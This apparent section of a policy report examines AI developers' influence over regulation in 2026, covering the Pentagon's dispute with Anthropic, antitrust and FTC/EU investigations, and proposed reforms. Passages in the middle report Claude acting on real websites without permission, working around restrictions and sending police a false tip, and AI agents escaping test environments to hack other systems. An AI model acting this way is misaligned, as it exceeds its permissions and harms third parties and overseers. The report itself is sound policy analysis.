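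That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the company, praised Claude's capabilities, and said that other suppliers would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

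Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military work. The government formally applied the label in early March. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government did not rebut the estimate. The agreement had been worth at most $100 million a year, so the government was threatening far more than the business in dispute.

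The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged its actions in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures while the case continued, then ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the label under the other law. The courts disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin found that it wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising the government. She pointed out that the day after Hegseth made the label final, the official who had written the risk assessment emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The appeals court's majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it saw as essential, not over the company's support for AI regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label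 on Anthropic*).

If the majority is right, the Pentagon mostly did what any large customer may do. Lin agreed that it could choose another supplier. If Lin is right about the motive, the government used its buying power to weaken an opponent in a policy debate. The breadth of the original ban supports her reading, as do Amodei's repeated offers to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Thayer (2026) defends the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first administration. He argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. This is a good reason to refuse such a supplier, but a weak one for stopping a contractor from using Claude in unrelated work.

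Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the appeals court's ruling, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk under the law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

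OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the department. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic within weeks. Government records described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) show that the military wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". The dispute therefore moved a decision about surveillance and weapons from one company to the executive branch. Congress had not made that decision, though many people would prefer elected officials to make such choices. A future supplier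 that shares Anthropic's doubts will know that insisting on them could lose it government work. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may also become more careful about publicising disputes.

Anthropic's broad and respectable support did not stop the Pentagon from acting against it, although in Carpenter's theory such a coalition makes an organisation politically risky to target. The court docket lists briefs on Anthropic's side from retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, employees of OpenAI and Google, and TechNet, the trade association that had pressed California to soften SB 53.

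Anthropic's technical advantage may have protected it better than its supporters did. In April it offered its new Mythos model to government agencies for cybersecurity, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using it. In September a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes the administration as not entirely aligned. Anthropic also kept its access to Congress, where some offices later asked it for draft legislation.

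### A failure that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reported that Claude had acted on real websites without permission, including sites run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, a small Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (*Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, The Business Times, October 2026). Anthropic said the overall impact was minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

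The disclosure also changed the government's tone. Ten days earlier, six companies had signed the White House accord on AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The one-page text called for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentioned possible future laws only vaguely. After the disclosure, according to VandeHei and Allen, the president's Super Intelligence Force made a "not optional" demand that every AI company report incidents and repair the harm. The executive claimed this power over the industry although Congress had not defined which incidents count or how quickly companies must report them.

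It is hard to say how much standing Anthropic lost, because Politico published the leaked draft bill a week later and the two sets of criticism would have been difficult to separate. The accord suggests that a poor safety record does little harm to a company's standing at the White House. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns some months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. OpenAI signed on the same terms as the others.

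A check that relies on reputation can also discourage honesty. Suppose a company loses 10 if it admits an incident, 40 if it hides the incident and is found out, and nothing if it hides the incident successfully. The company does better by hiding the incident if the chance of discovery is below 25%. If a law adds a penalty of 60 for concealment, that threshold falls to 10%. A reporting law can therefore help an honest company by making its less honest rivals disclose too. California's maximum fine of $1 million is probably too small to have much of this effect on the largest developers.

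### The antitrust suit

Amodei's plan to slow frontier AI development required competitors to agree, which antitrust law often forbids. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement, as shown by their public support for slowing down (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Executives can favour the same policy without having agreed on anything, so the subscribers will probably need evidence that the companies coordinated.

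Even a weak case can make companies cautious, because a plaintiff who wins an American antitrust case can collect three times the damage. If a slowdown cost ten million subscribers $1 a month each, a year's damage would be $120 million and the companies could owe $360 million.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is less likely than an exemption to shield a cartel, but it would also protect companies less, because private plaintiffs could still sue. A waiver could require a government observer, published minutes and seats for smaller developers. These conditions would make the talks slower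 and less frank, but would also make it harder to use safety as an excuse for fixing release dates or excluding newcomers.

Antitrust law restrains lobbying much less than it restrains private agreements between competitors. Since 1961 the US Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even if they hope it will hurt their rivals. The leading developers could campaign together for a statute that delays every new model by six months, but they could face a lawsuit if they privately agreed on the same delay. The law therefore pushes companies that want a common rule towards Congress. This gives other firms and the public a chance to object, though it doesn't reduce the companies' influence over statutes.

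### Investigations by the FTC and the European Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can demand evidence that private evaluators have to negotiate for. The agency was investigating possible violations by Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly wanted documents on their incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026). It then sought testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

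The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. That power is better suited to checking a company's safety claims than to deciding how safe a model should be, and it gives the agency little reason to examine what companies tell Congress. The president appoints the FTC's commissioners, and his administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. Retaliation is a less likely explanation than if Anthropic were the only target, because the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI too. But whatever the FTC's motive, its ability to demand any developer's internal documents gives the executive leverage over all of them.

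European officials have less reason to take sides in American disputes. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked other systems. Since August the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the European market, a power that California's and New York's laws don't give their regulators. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers internal testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If the lawyers are right, the Commission could do little about incidents that happen before a model goes on sale.

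### Expertise and money from outside the industry

These checks mostly respond to misconduct, but a company can legally shape a rule in its favor. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend changing the policy process through more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, stricter transparency and ethics requirements, greater access for civil society, and procedural safeguards.

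Expertise inside government helps limit this influence because an informed lawmaker has less need to defer. In the earlier example based on Aghion and Tirole's model, a committee with a 20% chance of working out the facts approved the company's proposal 64% of the time. Suppose new staff raise the committee's chance to 50%. The model also predicts that an adviser who expects to be overruled more often will investigate less, so suppose the company's chance of learning the facts falls from 80% to 60%.

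| | Few government experts | More government experts |
|---|---|---|
| The committee follows its own judgement | 20% | 50% |
| The company's proposal goes through | 64% | 30% |
| Neither knows enough, and nothing happens | 16% | 20% |

With expert staff, the company's share falls by more than half, but the committee does nothing slightly more often. Leaving aside their cost, the staff make the committee better off even when its interests are fairly close to the company's, unless the company's favourite option gives the committee more than about 88% of the benefit of its own favourite.

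Congress may struggle to hire and keep independent technical experts. AI companies can pay far more, and many qualified people have worked for one or hope to. Congress could also stop funding these experts, as it did in 1995 with the Office of Technology Assessment, which it had created in 1972 to advise it on technical questions. Experts employed by the executive branch may give lawmakers an independent view of the companies but not of the president.

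Independent funding would let researchers study AI companies without depending on them for grants or computing power. Governments could provide grants, but a government that dislikes the results can cut them. A compulsory levy on developers would be steadier, provided the companies had no say in who received the money. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with $20 billion in revenue would raise $20 million a year. But funding alone does not give researchers access to unreleased models, as METR's dealings with Anthropic show, so it helps most alongside a legal right to inspect.

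### Seeing drafts and who wrote them

Tran and colleagues found that civil society groups already supply plenty of evidence. They are more likely to lack early access to drafts and to the officials revising them. Providing this access takes time and favours groups with permanent staff over other people affected by the rule. Civil society groups also have their own donors and interests, so officials would need to ask them the same funding questions they ask companies. Giving these groups access also cannot protect a lawmaker from the kind of spending that Leading the Future directed against Alex Bores.

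Disclosing who drafted a text would take little effort. American lobbyists must report which bills and issues they worked on, but not the wording they proposed. Legislators could publish any substantial text they receive from outside, together with its author's name. The leak of Anthropic's draft had the same effect. Critics found its weak clauses, and Anthropic promised changes within days.

A company could avoid the disclosure rule by making its suggestions aloud or having a trade association submit them. Disclosure may also lead people to judge a clause by its author. Some of Anthropic's critics would presumably distrust a good clause if they knew the company had written it, and some of its admirers might trust a bad one. That risk seems tolerable, since lawmakers who receive a draft usually know its source already.

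### Expiry dates, revision and separate investigators

An expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider a rule, which is useful when they wrote it in a hurry with advice from the companies. The effect depends on which clauses expire. If duties on developers lapse after three years, a company that dislikes them only has to block their renewal, whereas if a ban on stricter state laws lapses, its supporters must win a vote to keep it. In Obernolte and Trahan's draft, the duties and the freeze on state powers would have lapsed together. Letting only the freeze expire would have given the public more protection against an early mistake.

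Expiry also restarts lobbying. Kerr and colleagues found that firms that already lobby respond fastest when an issue returns to Congress, so each renewal favours established companies. Letting an agency update the rules avoids repeated votes, and an agency can keep pace with new models better than Congress can. But this moves the lobbying to the agency and gives the president more control, since he usually chooses its leaders. Requiring the agency to give public reasons for each change, hold a comment period and submit to court review would limit these problems, but it would also cause delay.

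Separating investigation from rule-making, as the United States does for transport accidents, would address a different problem, that of developers investigating themselves. Anthropic, for example, investigated its own October incidents and decided what to publish. An independent board with a legal right to see a developer's records could investigate such incidents and recommend changes, but not write rules or block models. A president could not use the board directly to stop a company's product, but it could still embarrass regulators that ignored it. The main drawback is that others may take decades to act on its recommendations, which may be too slow for AI. A legal duty to answer each recommendation within a month would help a little.

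### What shutting the companies out would cost

The best objection to strict limits on influence is that they would keep out the people who know most about tests and safeguards. Without their advice, legislators might require a full evaluation within two days of training a model, when a credible one takes three weeks, and companies would have to break the law or run a worthless test. Ethics rules can also exclude useful experts. A two-year ban on recent employees of AI companies would have prevented Miles Brundage from reviewing the California report, although he had left OpenAI and went on to campaign for outside audits.

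This is a good argument for consulting companies, but not for letting them settle questions where their interests differ from the public's. A developer can tell legislators what an audit every 120 days would cost, and the legislators can decide whether the protection is worth it. Legislators can also ask for the evidence in writing, so that rival developers and outside researchers can dispute it. Companies will have good reasons to keep some of that evidence secret, particularly security details, so someone in government must be able to check it in private.

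Excluding one company would do more harm than applying the same limits to all of them. If Congress stopped consulting Anthropic because of its draft bill or its October incidents, legislators would still hear from companies such as Google, which wants developers to certify their own models, and Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code.
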